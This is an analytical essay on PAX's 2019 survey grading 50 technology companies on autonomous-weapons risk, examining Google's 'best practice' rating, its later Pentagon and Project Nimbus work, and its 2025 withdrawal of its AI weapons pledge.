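# Google's "best practice" rating in PAX's 2019 survey on autonomous weapons, and what became of it

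## What did PAX's survey measure, and how did it grade companies?

In August 2019 the Dutch peace organisation PAX published *Don't be evil?*, which graded 50 technology companies on the risk that their work would contribute to lethal autonomous weapons. Google received the best grade, "best practice", because it had promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. The company removed that promise in February 2025, and Human Rights Watch noted in *Tech Giant Backtracks on Its Own Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that Google's old red lines no longer apply. Google has since taken on classified work for the Pentagon. *When algorithms go to war*, published by PAX and the campaign group Privacy International in June 2026, is far more critical of Google and its peers.

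PAX defines a lethal autonomous weapon, popularly called a "killer robot", as a weapon that selects and attacks individual targets without meaningful human control. It could be a drone, tank, fighter jet or ship, with an algorithm determining whether to kill. PAX's booklet *Killer Robots* (2021) distinguishes such weapons from today's armed drones, which still have a human operator. PAX objected to software that chooses whom to attack, but saw no necessary problem with military AI that lands an aircraft, navigates or refuels.

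Many people object to these weapons on moral grounds because they think it is wrong to let a machine make life-and-death decisions. Slijper (2019) adds legal and strategic concerns in *Slippery Slope*, a companion report on the arms industry. An autonomous weapon might fail to tell civilians from combatants, or to judge whether the harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain. If it killed unlawfully, there might be no one to hold accountable. Fighting could escalate faster than people can react, and the weapons could spread widely because, unlike nuclear arms, they need no rare materials.

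The definition depends heavily on "meaningful human control", which has no agreed legal meaning. Campaigners use the phrase for how far a person must decide on each use of force. Two companies could both promise to preserve it, even if one meant that a person would pick every target and the other meant only that a person could call off an attack.

### Who PAX is and why it turned to technology companies

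PAX, formerly IKV Pax Christi, works to protect civilians in war and to end armed violence. It co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wanted an international treaty against fully autonomous weapons and had 129 member organisations in 60 countries by late October 2019. Ekelhof and Struyk (2014) set out eight objections to killer robots on PAX's behalf in *Deadly Decisions*, well before the survey. Klare (2019), in *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons*, an article for the Arms Control Association, calls PAX an advocacy group, which seems fair.

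The survey was part of a PAX project called Reprogramming War, which produced one report each on states, the technology sector, the arms industry, and universities and research institutes. In a blog post, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector*, PAX openly gave the project's aims as raising awareness in the private sector and working towards policies that would keep companies out of autonomous weapons. Research by an advocacy group can still be sound, but these aims help explain the survey's design, since a public grade puts pressure on a company to state its position, which PAX wanted.

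PAX surveyed technology companies because most progress in AI was happening in firms that sold mainly to civilians, and armed forces wanted access to it. This became clear in 2018, when news emerged that Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to interpret drone video under Project Maven. Google's staff protested, and the company then published its first AI principles (Fortune, 2025). The title of PAX's report plays on Google's former motto.

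Civilian products could also end up on the battlefield. *Don't Be Evil*, a September 2019 article in Clingendael Spectator by Daan Kayser and Alice Beck of PAX, gives the example of Microsoft's HoloLens augmented-reality goggles. Microsoft designed them for technicians, doctors and gamers, then won a $480 million contract to supply 100,000 headsets to the US military for training and combat. A company in that position might contribute to an autonomous weapon without intending to. By late 2019, 29 states had called for a ban on such weapons, but there was no international agreement, and Klare argued that this left a greater burden on company executives.

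### How the survey worked

PAX chose 50 companies from 12 countries for their actual or potential links to the military and sorted them into six fields: large technology groups, makers of chips and other hardware, developers of AI software, pattern-recognition firms, builders of autonomous drones and drone swarms, and makers of ground robots. The list ranged from Amazon and Samsung to small drone makers. Because PAX selected companies for these links, the results can't be generalized to the whole industry.

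PAX used a short questionnaire to ask each company whether it was aware of the debate over autonomous weapons, whether it had an official position, and what policy it had. PAX read the answers alongside public sources on each company's products, statements and military contracts.

PAX's survey of 50 arms producers later the same year gives a good idea of how such questions looked, although the technology companies received a different questionnaire. Slijper prints the two questions sent to the arms producers. The first asked whether the company was currently researching, developing or producing lethal autonomous weapons or key components for them, with the options "yes", "no" and "prefer not to answer". The second asked whether the company had a position or policy to ensure that its work did not contribute to such weapons, and invited it to share the policy or explain why it had none. A company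 could answer both questions in a few lines, and neither asked for documents. PAX graded the arms producers and the technology companies on a three-step scale, using similar criteria.

For the technology companies PAX applied three criteria:

1. Is the company developing technology that could be relevant to lethal autonomous weapons?
2. Does it work on relevant military projects?
3. Has it committed not to contribute to the development of such weapons?

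The first criterion did little to separate the companies, since PAX had selected all of them for work in relevant fields. PAX interpreted the second fairly broadly. Gronlund (2019) compiled a table of the results in *New Report* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, and the projects listed there include police and border-security work as well as military contracts. Meeting the third criterion could keep a company with military customers out of the worst grade.

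Seven companies came out as best practice, 22 as medium concern and 21 as high concern.

### Two definitions of best practice

PAX defined its top grade in two different ways. In the report's summary and in its press release, *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots*, PAX required that a company "must have clearly committed" to ensuring its technology would not be used to develop or produce lethal autonomous weapons. In the key to the table of grades, it required only that the company answer the survey and explain its policy.

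The other grades have the same split. By the summary, a company was of high concern if it developed relevant technology, worked on military projects and had not yet committed to stay out of autonomous weapons. By the key, it was of high concern if it worked on military applications of relevant technology and had not answered. The key amounts to a small grid:

| | Answered and explained its policy | Answered only that it was not working on autonomous weapons | Did not answer |
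|---|---|---|---|
| Works on military applications | Best practice | Medium concern | High concern |
| Not known to work on military applications | Best practice | Not covered | Medium concern |

The gap in the grid affected at least one company. Percepto, an Israeli maker of patrol drones for industry, told PAX that lethal weapons were completely outside the scope of its work. PAX still graded it medium concern, the same grade it would have given a company with no known military work that never replied to the survey.

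IBM's rating suggests that PAX used the definition in the key rather than the one in the summary. IBM had a long record of military contracts, including supercomputers for nuclear weapons research. It told PAX that it was not currently developing lethal autonomous weapons, but made no commitment about the future. IBM belonged in the high-concern group by the summary's wording, but PAX rated it medium concern, which matches the key.

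The grade given to Hivemapper, an American mapping company, suggests that PAX could be lenient at the top of the scale too. Hivemapper's founder had signed an open letter on autonomous weapons in 2015 and wrote in answer to the survey that "we absolutely want to see a world where humans are in control". This expresses a hope, and it is hard to find in it a clear commitment about what customers may do with Hivemapper's software. PAX may have had other evidence, but it gave the company the same grade as firms that reported contractual bans on military use.

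Even the stricter definition covered only autonomous weapons, so a company could meet it and still make other weapons. The seven companies with the top grade included General Robotics, which builds a remotely controlled armed robot and had told PAX that a human must take the final decision.

### What silence cost a company

Under the key, a company with military work went from medium to high concern if it didn't answer the survey. The drop was larger if the company had a policy it could have explained. Oracle and IBM show the effect. Both had bid for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract, and failed to qualify. Oracle was graded high concern, and under the key its grade differed from IBM's because IBM had replied.

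Grading this way is arguably reasonable, because PAX was judging risk, and a military contractor that will not say what limits it sets on its work gives outsiders less reason for confidence than one that will. PAX also reported that it had sent "numerous requests" to several of the silent companies, including the defence technology firms Anduril and Palantir. In the press release, Slijper, the report's lead author, asked why companies like Microsoft and Amazon were "not denying" that they were developing these weapons.

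A company may not respond to a survey for many reasons. It may have a policy of ignoring questionnaires, or its lawyers may advise against any statement on weapons, and an outsider can't learn much from either about what it builds. When Slijper tried to contact CASC, a large Chinese state-owned arms producer, his email to the only public address he could find bounced, and the company's website had no contact form. PAX graded CASC as high concern. That grade may well be right, because CASC makes loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears, but the lack of a response is not evidence for it.

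News coverage tended not to distinguish companies that were building autonomous weapons from those that had not answered a question about them. PAX's press release said that companies "may be" putting the world at risk. The Agence France-Presse story, which the South China Morning Post ran as *US tech giants ‘putting world at risk of killer AI’, study finds*, dropped the "may" and said Amazon, Microsoft and Intel were putting the world at risk "through killer robot development". The grades could not support that claim, because a rating of high concern meant only that a company had relevant technology, did military work and had made no commitment on autonomous weapons.

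### Answers that PAX did not check

PAX assumed that companies' answers were true. It did not audit them, inspect products or ask to see the contracts and internal rules that companies described. Its press release nonetheless presented two companies' assurances as a finding, in a subheading that began "Google and IBM aren't building lethal Autonomous Weapons".

An organisation of PAX's size could hardly have done much more. Companies do not publish full technical details of their military work, so in the arms-industry report Slijper declined to draw conclusions about how autonomous particular products were. He also knew that companies could easily adopt the right wording. He observed that arms companies had begun to change their websites as the public debate grew, and that many that had once advertised autonomy now mentioned a "human in the loop".

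PAX could partly check the second criterion against public sources, because military contracts are often reported in the press or announced by governments. It could check the third much less, because whether a company keeps a commitment depends on later decisions, which PAX could not have learned from a questionnaire in 2019. The survey therefore measured a company's stated position and as much of its military business as was publicly visible at the time.

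### What PAX asked companies to do

PAX's recommendations were a good deal more demanding than its grades. It wanted companies to commit publicly to not contributing to lethal autonomous weapons, and to back the commitment with a clear policy. Kayser and Beck list the measures that such a policy should include:

- an ethics committee should assess each new project;
- the company should assess all the technology it develops, with its potential uses and implications;
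- contracts, especially those with defence ministries and arms producers, should bar the use of the technology in lethal autonomous weapons.

Finally, employees should know what they are working on and be free to discuss their concerns. PAX encouraged technology workers to raise concerns themselves, as Google's staff had done over Project Maven.

The public commitment was the easiest of these steps. More than 240 companies and organisations had already signed a pledge never to develop, produce or use lethal autonomous weapons. The contract clause was probably the strongest step, because it would bind the customer as well as the supplier and would still apply if the supplier changed its policy, at least until the contract ended. One of the seven best-practice companies, the Russian firm VisionLabs, told PAX that its contracts already prohibited military use and that it monitored what its partners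 built. PAX presented this as a good example, but neither definition of best practice required a contract clause or an ethics committee.

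## Why did PAX rate Google as best practice?

Google got the top grade because it had publicly promised not to build AI for weapons and repeated the promise when PAX asked. It first made the promise in June 2018, after months of protest by its staff over Project Maven.

### From Project Maven to the AI Principles

Google won the Maven work in September 2017. The Intercept (2018) reported that the Pentagon wanted machine learning to help analysts interpret video from its 1,100 drones, partly to improve the targeting of air strikes on the Islamic State. According to The Intercept (2019), the software labelled buildings and other objects in the footage, which helped analysts identify targets. Google held the contract through another firm, ECS Federal, and the public learned of it only in March 2018, when Gizmodo and The Intercept reported it.

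Google told Gizmodo that its technology was for "non-offensive uses only", according to Global News. Executives played Maven down as a $9 million contract, but the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

In April, employees sent an open letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The New York Times counted more than 3,100 signatures, and the total later reached almost 4,000. The signatories asked Google to cancel Maven and to adopt a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". They added that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties", as quoted in Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*. About a dozen employees resigned in May, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Google to Separate from Project Maven*, and more than 700 academics signed their own letter.

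On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it ended in March 2019. Google did not promise to stay out of other military AI work. Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, later said that the decision concerned "a discrete contract" and was not a broader statement about working with the Defense Department (Defense One, *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department*, 2019).

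### What the weapons pledge covered

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, in a post called *AI at Google*. Google said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons, or for any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or to "directly facilitate injury" to them. It also said it would continue to work with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It would "actively look for more ways" to help them.

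Google's pledge covered every kind of weapon, not just the lethal autonomous weapons PAX was concerned with. If a person picks each target for a remotely controlled gun, the gun is not a lethal autonomous weapon by PAX's definition, but designing AI for it would still have broken Google's pledge. General Robotics builds an armed robot of roughly this kind, so it could not have made the same pledge.

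In another way, the pledge was narrower, because it depended on a technology's principal purpose and most of what Google sells has no single purpose. Armed forces can use an image-recognition model or a rented server to find targets, but injuring people is not the main purpose of either. The word "implementation" might cover a general tool that someone has built into a weapon, but Google did not explain how it read the word. The promise not to "design or deploy" also concerned Google's own actions and hardly addressed what customers might do.

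Google addressed customers' uses elsewhere in the principles, promising to "work to limit potentially harmful or abusive applications". In judging likely uses, it would consider, among other things, whether it was supplying general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer or building something custom. This suggests that Google would accept less responsibility for an off-the-shelf product than for one it had built to order. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist quoted in Santa Clara University's *Google CEO* (2018), asked what responsibility a developer keeps for a technology after releasing it, a question Google did not settle in its pledge.

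It also did not mention autonomous weapons or human control over the use of force. Google came closest with a general principle that its AI would be subject to "appropriate human direction and control", but it did not define "appropriate".

It isn't clear whether the pledge would have ruled out Maven. Software that helps analysts identify targets for air strikes could be said to "directly facilitate injury". But the software only labelled what was in the footage, and people decided what to do about it. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, insisted that Maven was "not a weapons project". Google published the pledge with nine months left on its Maven contract, which it chose to complete. Perhaps management thought Maven was compatible with the pledge, or perhaps it didn't want to break a contract.

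Some observers noticed the loose wording at the time. Fortune's report on the announcement was headlined *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Google also left itself room to change its mind. The 2018 post mentioned a "willingness to adapt our approach", and a later edition of Google's *AI Principles* added that the list of excluded applications "may evolve".

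### The withdrawal from JEDI

On 8 October 2018 Google said that it would not bid for JEDI, the Pentagon cloud contract, because it could not be sure that the work would align with its AI Principles and because parts of the contract were beyond its government security certifications. The missing certifications were a serious obstacle. Firstpost reported that Google had provisional certification to handle government data at the "moderate" level, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances.

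Google also objected to the Pentagon's plan to choose a single supplier. Silicon Republic's *No return to JEDI as Google walks away from $10bn Pentagon cloud* quotes Google as saying that it would have submitted "a compelling solution for portions of it" if several companies could have shared the contract. Edwards (2018) reported that Aileen Black, a Google executive, said the company was "heavily pursuing" contracts open to more than one cloud provider.

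Google's withdrawal from JEDI is therefore weak evidence that it was turning down military work on principle. This matters for the comparison with Amazon and Microsoft, because Kayser and Beck, writing in Clingendael Spectator, cited those companies' JEDI bids as a reason for concern. They quoted a Pentagon official who said the programme was "truly about increasing the lethality of our department". Google had been willing to take part of the same contract on different terms, and it won a share of its successor, JWCC, in 2022.

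### Maven work on Google's cloud

Google kept some connection with Maven after its contract ended. In March 2019 The Intercept obtained an email in which Walker said that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over the image-recognition work and run some of it on "off-the-shelf Google Cloud Platform". He specified that this meant basic computing and excluded Google's cloud AI services. Google's internal ethics review had approved the new company. Walker did not say which tasks would run on Google's machines or how Google would be paid.

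The arrangement was probably consistent with the wording of the pledge, since basic computing is a very general-purpose product. It was much harder to reconcile with the staff letter, whose signatories had specifically objected to passing moral responsibility to third parties.

It also fits poorly with the stricter of PAX's two definitions of best practice, which requires a company to have committed to ensuring that its technology would not be used to develop lethal autonomous weapons. Kayser and Beck thought that Maven's video analysis "could provide the basis for automatic targeting and autonomous weapon systems". If they were right, Google had agreed to supply computing power to a project that could lead to such weapons five months before PAX rated it as best practice.

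Kayser and Beck wrote only that Google had decided not to renew its contract. PAX did not mention the cloud arrangement in its press release or its blog post on best practice either. If PAX had considered the arrangement, it might have questioned Google more closely. The grade would not necessarily have changed, because under the key to PAX's table, military work did not count against a company that explained its policy.

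### Google's answer to the survey

In its answer, Google restated the pledge and said it had set up "a formal review structure to assess new projects, products and deals". It had carried out more than 100 reviews, looking at the scale, severity and likelihood of the best and worst outcomes in each case.

Google had already used almost the same words in December 2018, in a post called *Google AI Principles updates, six months in*. The figure of 100 reviews was therefore eight months old when PAX published it.

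The December post describes the reviews in more detail. A "responsible innovation team", which included ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, assessed projects first. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, provided technical advice, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. Most of the projects reviewed had complied with the principles. Google had modified some, such as research on visual speech recognition, and had held back a general-purpose facial recognition service while it worked through technology and policy questions.

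The facial recognition decision counts in Google's favour because it shows that reviewers could stop a product with many legitimate uses. But none of Google's examples involved a military customer, and the company did not say how many deals it had refused. The number of reviews shows that Google had a working process but reveals little about how strictly it reviewed work for the Pentagon.

### How other companies' answers compared

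PAX rated IBM as medium concern based on an answer that covered only IBM's current work and left open how others might use its technology. Google had a published rule about its future conduct and had at least promised to work to limit harmful uses by others.

Microsoft and Amazon, both rated high concern, could have been rated best practice instead if they had replied to the questionnaire and explained a policy, even while bidding for JEDI. Under the same rule, Google's Pentagon work would have put it in the high-concern group if it had ignored the questionnaire, even though its AI Principles were public.

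Some companies with the same grade as Google had made stronger promises, distancing themselves from military work in general, while Google was looking for more of it. SoftBank, the Japanese group that then owned the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said it had no weapons business and "no intention to develop technologies that could be used for military purposes". VisionLabs prohibited military use in its contracts.

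Animal Dynamics, a British company, told PAX that it would not weaponise its products or give them "kinetic" functions (the ability to strike something). Its chief executive, Alex Caccia, said that the company's charter and its relationship with Oxford University required this. Such a commitment is probably harder to abandon than a corporate policy, which management can rewrite on its own. According to PAX's blog post, Caccia still thought that governments urgently needed to legislate against harmful uses of autonomy.

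### Google and PAX's recommended steps

By August 2019 Google had clearly taken some of the steps that PAX recommended:

| PAX's recommendation | What Google had done | Did Google meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons | Pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons | Mostly, but general-purpose tools could still contribute |
| Set a clear policy | Published the AI Principles | Yes, although key terms were undefined |
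| Have an ethics committee assess each new project | Set up internal reviews and completed more than 100 | In part |
| Assess all technology and its potential uses | Promised to evaluate likely uses | Unclear |
| Bar use in lethal autonomous weapons through contracts | Mentioned no such clause in its principles or its answer to PAX | No sign of it, but its contracts were not public |
| Inform employees and let them discuss concerns | Offered ethics training and talks | Not on Maven at first; unclear by 2019 |

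The reviews probably did not reach every project. A little over 100 reviews in six months is few for a company of Google's size. Google also said in the December post that it wanted teams to consider "how and whether" the principles affected their work, which suggests that reviewers relied at least partly on teams to bring projects to them.

Google's record of openness with employees about Maven was poor. According to Defense One, Shanahan said the company had "made a strategic decision" not to talk about the project, and he partly blamed that decision for the confusion that followed. Google had since started an ethics course, but only a little over 100 employees had tried it by December 2018. Employees also can't learn from an ethics course which military contracts their own work supports.

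The missing contract clause seems the most serious gap. Google intended to keep selling to the military, and its pledge was weakest on what customers did with general-purpose products. A clause could have addressed that weakness.

### How PAX and the press presented the grade

In its press release, PAX said Google "leads the way among large tech companies putting proper safeguards in place". The grades did not support this, since PAX did not rank companies within each group. SoftBank, also a large technology company, had the same grade and had made a broader promise. Pairing Google with IBM in the subheading could also suggest that they had done equally well.

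Most of the coverage was about the companies that had done badly in the survey. *Amazon, Microsoft, 'putting world at risk of killer AI'* (Ahmed, 2019), an Agence France-Presse story that the South China Morning Post also ran, began with Amazon, Microsoft and Intel. Further down, it named Google and SoftBank among the seven companies with the top grade. In RTÉ's version, the three American companies "could spearhead a global AI arms race".

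Klare also reported correctly that Google was one of seven companies rated best practice. The others included SoftBank, VisionLabs, Animal Dynamics, General Robotics and Hivemapper. But a photo caption in Klare's article credited Google with following best practice in "ensuring their technology is not used" for lethal autonomous weapons. Google had promised only to limit harmful uses of its technology, not to ensure that they never happen.

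## Did Google's military work fit the rating while the weapons pledge stood?

Google's military and intelligence business grew considerably after PAX rated the company in August 2019. Most of what it sold up to January 2025 was general-purpose cloud computing, which the weapons pledge hardly restricted, and there is no public evidence that it built an autonomous weapon. It is harder to say whether Google kept its pledge, mainly because of its work in Israel.

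In 2019 Walker told a conference on AI and national security that Google was "eager to do more" for the Defense Department and was seeking further certifications to handle classified data, Defense One reported.

### Contracts with US agencies

In November 2020 the CIA chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and IBM as suppliers for Commercial Cloud Enterprise, a cloud contract for itself and 16 other intelligence agencies. According to Nextgov's *CIA Awards Secret Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Contract* (2020), procurement documents indicated that it could be worth "tens of billions" of dollars over 15 years. The five companies would compete for individual orders for computing infrastructure, software and professional services, so the award did not guarantee Google any particular work. Orders could be classified up to top secret, but only Amazon could handle top-secret work at the time.

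The CIA did not publish the contract, and outsiders can't tell from the announcement which orders Google later won. Renting servers to an intelligence agency would not have broken the weapons pledge. Professional services are harder to judge, because a supplier's engineers may adapt a product to one agency's needs.

Google also supplied a video database for surveillance towers on the US border. The database is not a weapon, and its main purpose is not to injure anyone. Another part of the 2018 principles, which Fortune (2018) reproduced, seems more relevant to both the towers and the intelligence contract. There, Google ruled out technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". But states routinely watch their borders and spy on each other, and Google did not say which norms it meant. PAX might have taken an interest in the towers even if the weapons pledge did not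 cover them, since in 2019 it had counted border-security work among other companies' relevant projects.

The Pentagon's JWCC contract was more controversial among Google's staff because Google had withdrawn from its predecessor, JEDI, partly over the company's AI Principles. In November 2021, a question about the new contract drew almost 1,000 employee votes before a weekly staff meeting. Pichai read it aloud, according to NBC DFW's *Google's Pursuit of Military Cloud Deal Was Among Top Issues*: "What changed? What is the bid about and why is it ok?"

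Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, replied that there would be many areas where Google could help "with no conflict to Google's AI principles". The Pentagon planned to use several suppliers, so "no single vendor has to do all the work". He mentioned weather prediction, cancer detection with the military and aircraft maintenance for the Air Force as examples of Google's existing government work. He did not say what kind of JWCC work Google would refuse.

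Kurian had a point about the number of suppliers, because a sole supplier would have had to take whatever the Pentagon put on its cloud, while one of several could leave some jobs to its competitors. But Google could only turn down work it recognised as a problem, and a customer renting storage and computing power may not explain what it uses them for.

In December 2022 Google won a share of the $9 billion contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Copp and O'Brien (2022) reported that the new network was meant to give military personnel access to unclassified, secret and top-secret data. This was plainly military work, and officers might well use such a network when planning attacks. But the pledge's wording did not obviously cover it, because the network's main purpose was to store and move information.

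### Custom AI work and general use of the cloud

In 2021 a Google spokesperson said that the AI Principles applied to custom AI work, not to general use of Google Cloud. On this reading, Google could sell its standard products to any army without checking whether the pledge allowed it.

Suppose an army wants software that finds tanks in aerial photographs, so that its officers can decide which ones to bomb. If it hired Google to build the software, Google's engineers would train it on pictures of tanks and adjust it for the army, knowing what it was for. The pledge would arguably forbid this custom AI work, because the software would "directly facilitate injury". The army could instead open a cloud account and run the same photographs through a standard image-recognition service that other customers use to inspect factory parts. The principles would not apply on the spokesperson's reading,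 even if the two tools were identical and the officers bombed the same tanks.

The 2018 principles give this reading some support. Google had listed four factors that it would consider when judging the likely uses of a technology, and two of them clearly favour the standard service:

| Factor in Google's principles | Tool built to order for the army | Same tool bought as a standard cloud service |
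|---|---|---|
| Primary purpose, and how adaptable the tool is to harmful use | Finding tanks | Recognising objects in general, but adaptable to finding tanks |
| Whether the technology is unique or generally available | Unique | Generally available |
| Scale of the impact | Depends on the army | Depends on the army |
| Google's involvement | Custom solution | General-purpose tool |

However, Google had presented these as factors to weigh in each case. The spokesperson treated one of them as a cutoff beyond which no weighing was needed.

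The reading is also hard to reconcile with what Google told its cloud customers on the day it published the pledge. In a post called *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Google said that the company, "including Google Cloud, will not support the use of AI for weaponized systems", and that it would therefore not pursue certain government contracts. Few customers would have guessed from this that the principles did not cover general use of Google Cloud. "Support the use" is also broader than the pledge's "design or deploy", and could easily cover a standard service.

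Google was also stricter in March 2019, when it let another company use Google's basic computing services for Maven work but not its cloud AI services. By 2021 the spokesperson no longer made that distinction. An army that rents only a server has to find or write its own image-recognition software, while one that buys a cloud AI service gets software Google designed.

There is a reasonable case for treating standard products differently, because a cloud company has too many customers to investigate what each one does, and many would object if it tried. Google had separate rules for these products in its acceptable use policy. In a paper on AI and trust, Google said it had "infused these values", meaning those of the AI Principles, into that policy. According to TIME, the policy forbids customers from using Google's products for "violence that can cause death, serious harm, or injury". Taken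 literally, this rule is stricter than the weapons pledge and would prohibit much of what an army does in wartime.

Several Google workers told TIME in April 2024 that, for privacy reasons, the company had little insight into how government customers used its infrastructure. This could make the policy hard to enforce, because Google might find it difficult or even impossible to learn that one of these customers had broken it.

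### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. TIME reported in April 2024 that under this deal Google had a direct contract to supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli military.

Google consistently said that, under Nimbus, Israeli ministries ran their work on its ordinary commercial cloud and had agreed to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. It also said the work was "not directed at highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence.

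The contract seems to have been much looser than this suggests. Privacy International's *Big Tech's bind with military and intelligence agencies* quotes an Israeli contract document under which the government "may make any use of any service" the supplier offers. It also cites internal Google documents, obtained by The Intercept, that mention "adjusted Terms of Service" for Israel. In 2020, before Google won the contract, one of its lawyers warned that Israel would have a "unilateral right to impose contract changes" and that Google would have "almost no ability to sue" for damages over breaches. According to another internal report, which The Intercept analysed in May 2025, Google could not control what the Israeli government or military did with its services.

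These documents undermine Google's main assurance, though they do not show that Israel used Google's cloud for weapons. A supplier that can't see or restrict how a customer uses its products can't easily rule out a particular use. Google may have chosen the phrase "not directed at" with this in mind, since it describes the contract's purpose and leaves open what Israel later did under it.

Google also knew about the risk before it signed. *Google and Amazon* (Gedlu, 2026), a post for the digital-rights group EFF, cites reporting that Google's lawyers and policy staff had warned that its cloud services could be linked to human rights abuses. In September 2024, EFF wrote to Google's head of human rights, contrasting reports of the Israeli military's interest in Google's cloud and AI with the company's AI Principles (EFF, 2024). EFF understood Google to have promised that its AI would not be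 used for unlawful surveillance, but on the spokesperson's reading, Google had promised much less.

### Accusations that Google broke its pledge

Three accounts from 2024 to 2026 go beyond the terms of the contract and concern what Google staff did or feared.

In May 2024 nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind, about 5% of the AI lab's staff, signed a letter asking its leaders to end the lab's involvement with armed forces. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised the founders that no one would use the lab's technology for military or surveillance purposes. According to TIME, the ethics board meant to oversee the technology's uses met only once, and the AI Principles soon took its place. Google then bundled DeepMind's technology into its cloud products and sold it to governments, including Israel's defence ministry.

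The signatories wrote that "any involvement with military and weapon manufacturing" went against Google's AI Principles. This overstates the principles, since Google had announced in the same 2018 post that it would keep working with the military. The letter fits the 2014 promise much better. Because it relied on press reports, it is better evidence of how staff understood Google's commitments than of what Israel did with the technology.

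The letter asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, to cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and to set up a body to prevent such use. Google told TIME that it complied with its AI Principles and repeated its statement about Nimbus. One signatory called that statement "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser". At a staff meeting in June, Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that the lab would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers were legally bound by Google's terms. Three months after the letter circulated, Google had met none of the demands, according to four people with knowledge of the matter.

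In January 2025, The Washington Post reported that Google employees had rushed to give the Israeli military more access to AI tools in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. One employee warned colleagues in an internal document that Israel might turn to Amazon if Google did not approve the defence ministry's requests for more AI capacity. Google maintained that Nimbus was not meant for military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. That could still be true if the ministry wanted the tools for translation or office work, but its urgent requests for AI at the start of a war gave Google a good reason to check.

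The most specific accusation appeared a year later, in The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026). A former employee had filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, claiming that Google had misled investors by breaking its published principles. According to documents in the complaint, someone with an Israeli military email address contacted Google's cloud support in July 2024 for help making Google's Gemini AI models more reliable at identifying drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. The name matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology firm that the complaint describes as a military contractor. Google's staff made suggestions and ran internal tests, and the customer eventually reported that the problem had resolved itself.

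Google agreed that it had answered the request but denied breaking its principles. It said it had given "standard, help desk information" and no further technical assistance. The account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, too little, in Google's view, for any meaningful use.

That last claim is doubtful. The Post noted that one of Google's video-analysis services charges 15 cents a minute to track objects, after a free allowance, so $200 pays for about 22 hours of footage. Gemini may have cost more or less. Twenty-two hours a month is far too little to run a surveillance programme, but it is plenty for testing whether a tool works on military video. The rest of the complaint is harder to assess, because it links the work to Gaza without citing specific evidence and the regulator would not comment on it.

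### Autonomous weapons, the pledge and best practice

None of these accounts describes Google building a lethal autonomous weapon, or software that decides whom to attack. The CloudEx request comes closest, because an autonomous weapon would need to recognise soldiers and vehicles. But software that does this would also help a human analyst, and nothing in the complaint suggests that anyone connected it to a weapon. The DeepMind letter linked to reports alleging that Israel used AI to select bombing targets in Gaza, but this doesn't establish that Google's products selected them. Much of the relevant work is secret, so the lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring.

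Whether Google broke its pledge depends largely on how one reads it. If the pledge covered only custom AI work, the public record shows no clear breach, and the main dispute is over how much Google's staff did for CloudEx. If Google meant what it told cloud customers in 2018, helping a military contractor to spot soldiers from the air looks like the kind of work it had ruled out. That help is also very similar to Project Maven, which led Google to write the principles. The small size of the account is a weak defence, because the passage on weapons set no minimum size.

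Under the key to PAX's table, Google would have kept its best-practice grade throughout, since it still had a policy it could explain. It would have struggled to meet the stricter definition, which was about ensuring that its technology stayed out of autonomous weapons. Google could not ensure this if the contract let the Israeli government use any service as it liked. The acceptable use policy was perhaps the nearest thing Google had to the contract clause PAX recommended, but it was least dependable with that government, the customer for whom it mattered most.

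Google's record on PAX's other recommendations was mixed. Its lawyers and policy staff examined the risks of Nimbus, but the company went ahead despite their warnings. Employees could challenge Pichai about JWCC in front of the whole company. In April 2024, after some staff held sit-ins over the Israeli contract, Google fired more than 50 workers, according to a group representing them. A sit-in goes well beyond the free discussion PAX had in mind, but so many firings may have discouraged other employees from speaking up.

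## How would Google rate after dropping the pledge in February 2025?

Google would probably be rated high concern under the stricter of PAX's two definitions, because it has taken on more direct military work and no longer has a clear public commitment to stay out of autonomous weapons. Under the key to PAX's table, it could still get any of the three grades, depending on how it answered the survey.

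### What replaced the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list of AI applications it had promised not to pursue. The weapons pledge was one of the four items.

| Subject | Principles of 2018 | Principles since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google would not design or deploy AI for them | No mention |
| Surveillance | No technology that violates "internationally accepted norms" | No mention |
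| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Oversight, due diligence and feedback to "align with" such principles |
| Harm | No technology likely to cause overall harm | Likely benefits should substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |
| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |

The promise of "appropriate" human oversight wasn't really new, but the 2018 principles also banned weapons work. That promise is now the part of the principles most relevant to autonomous weapons, and Google still has not defined "appropriate".

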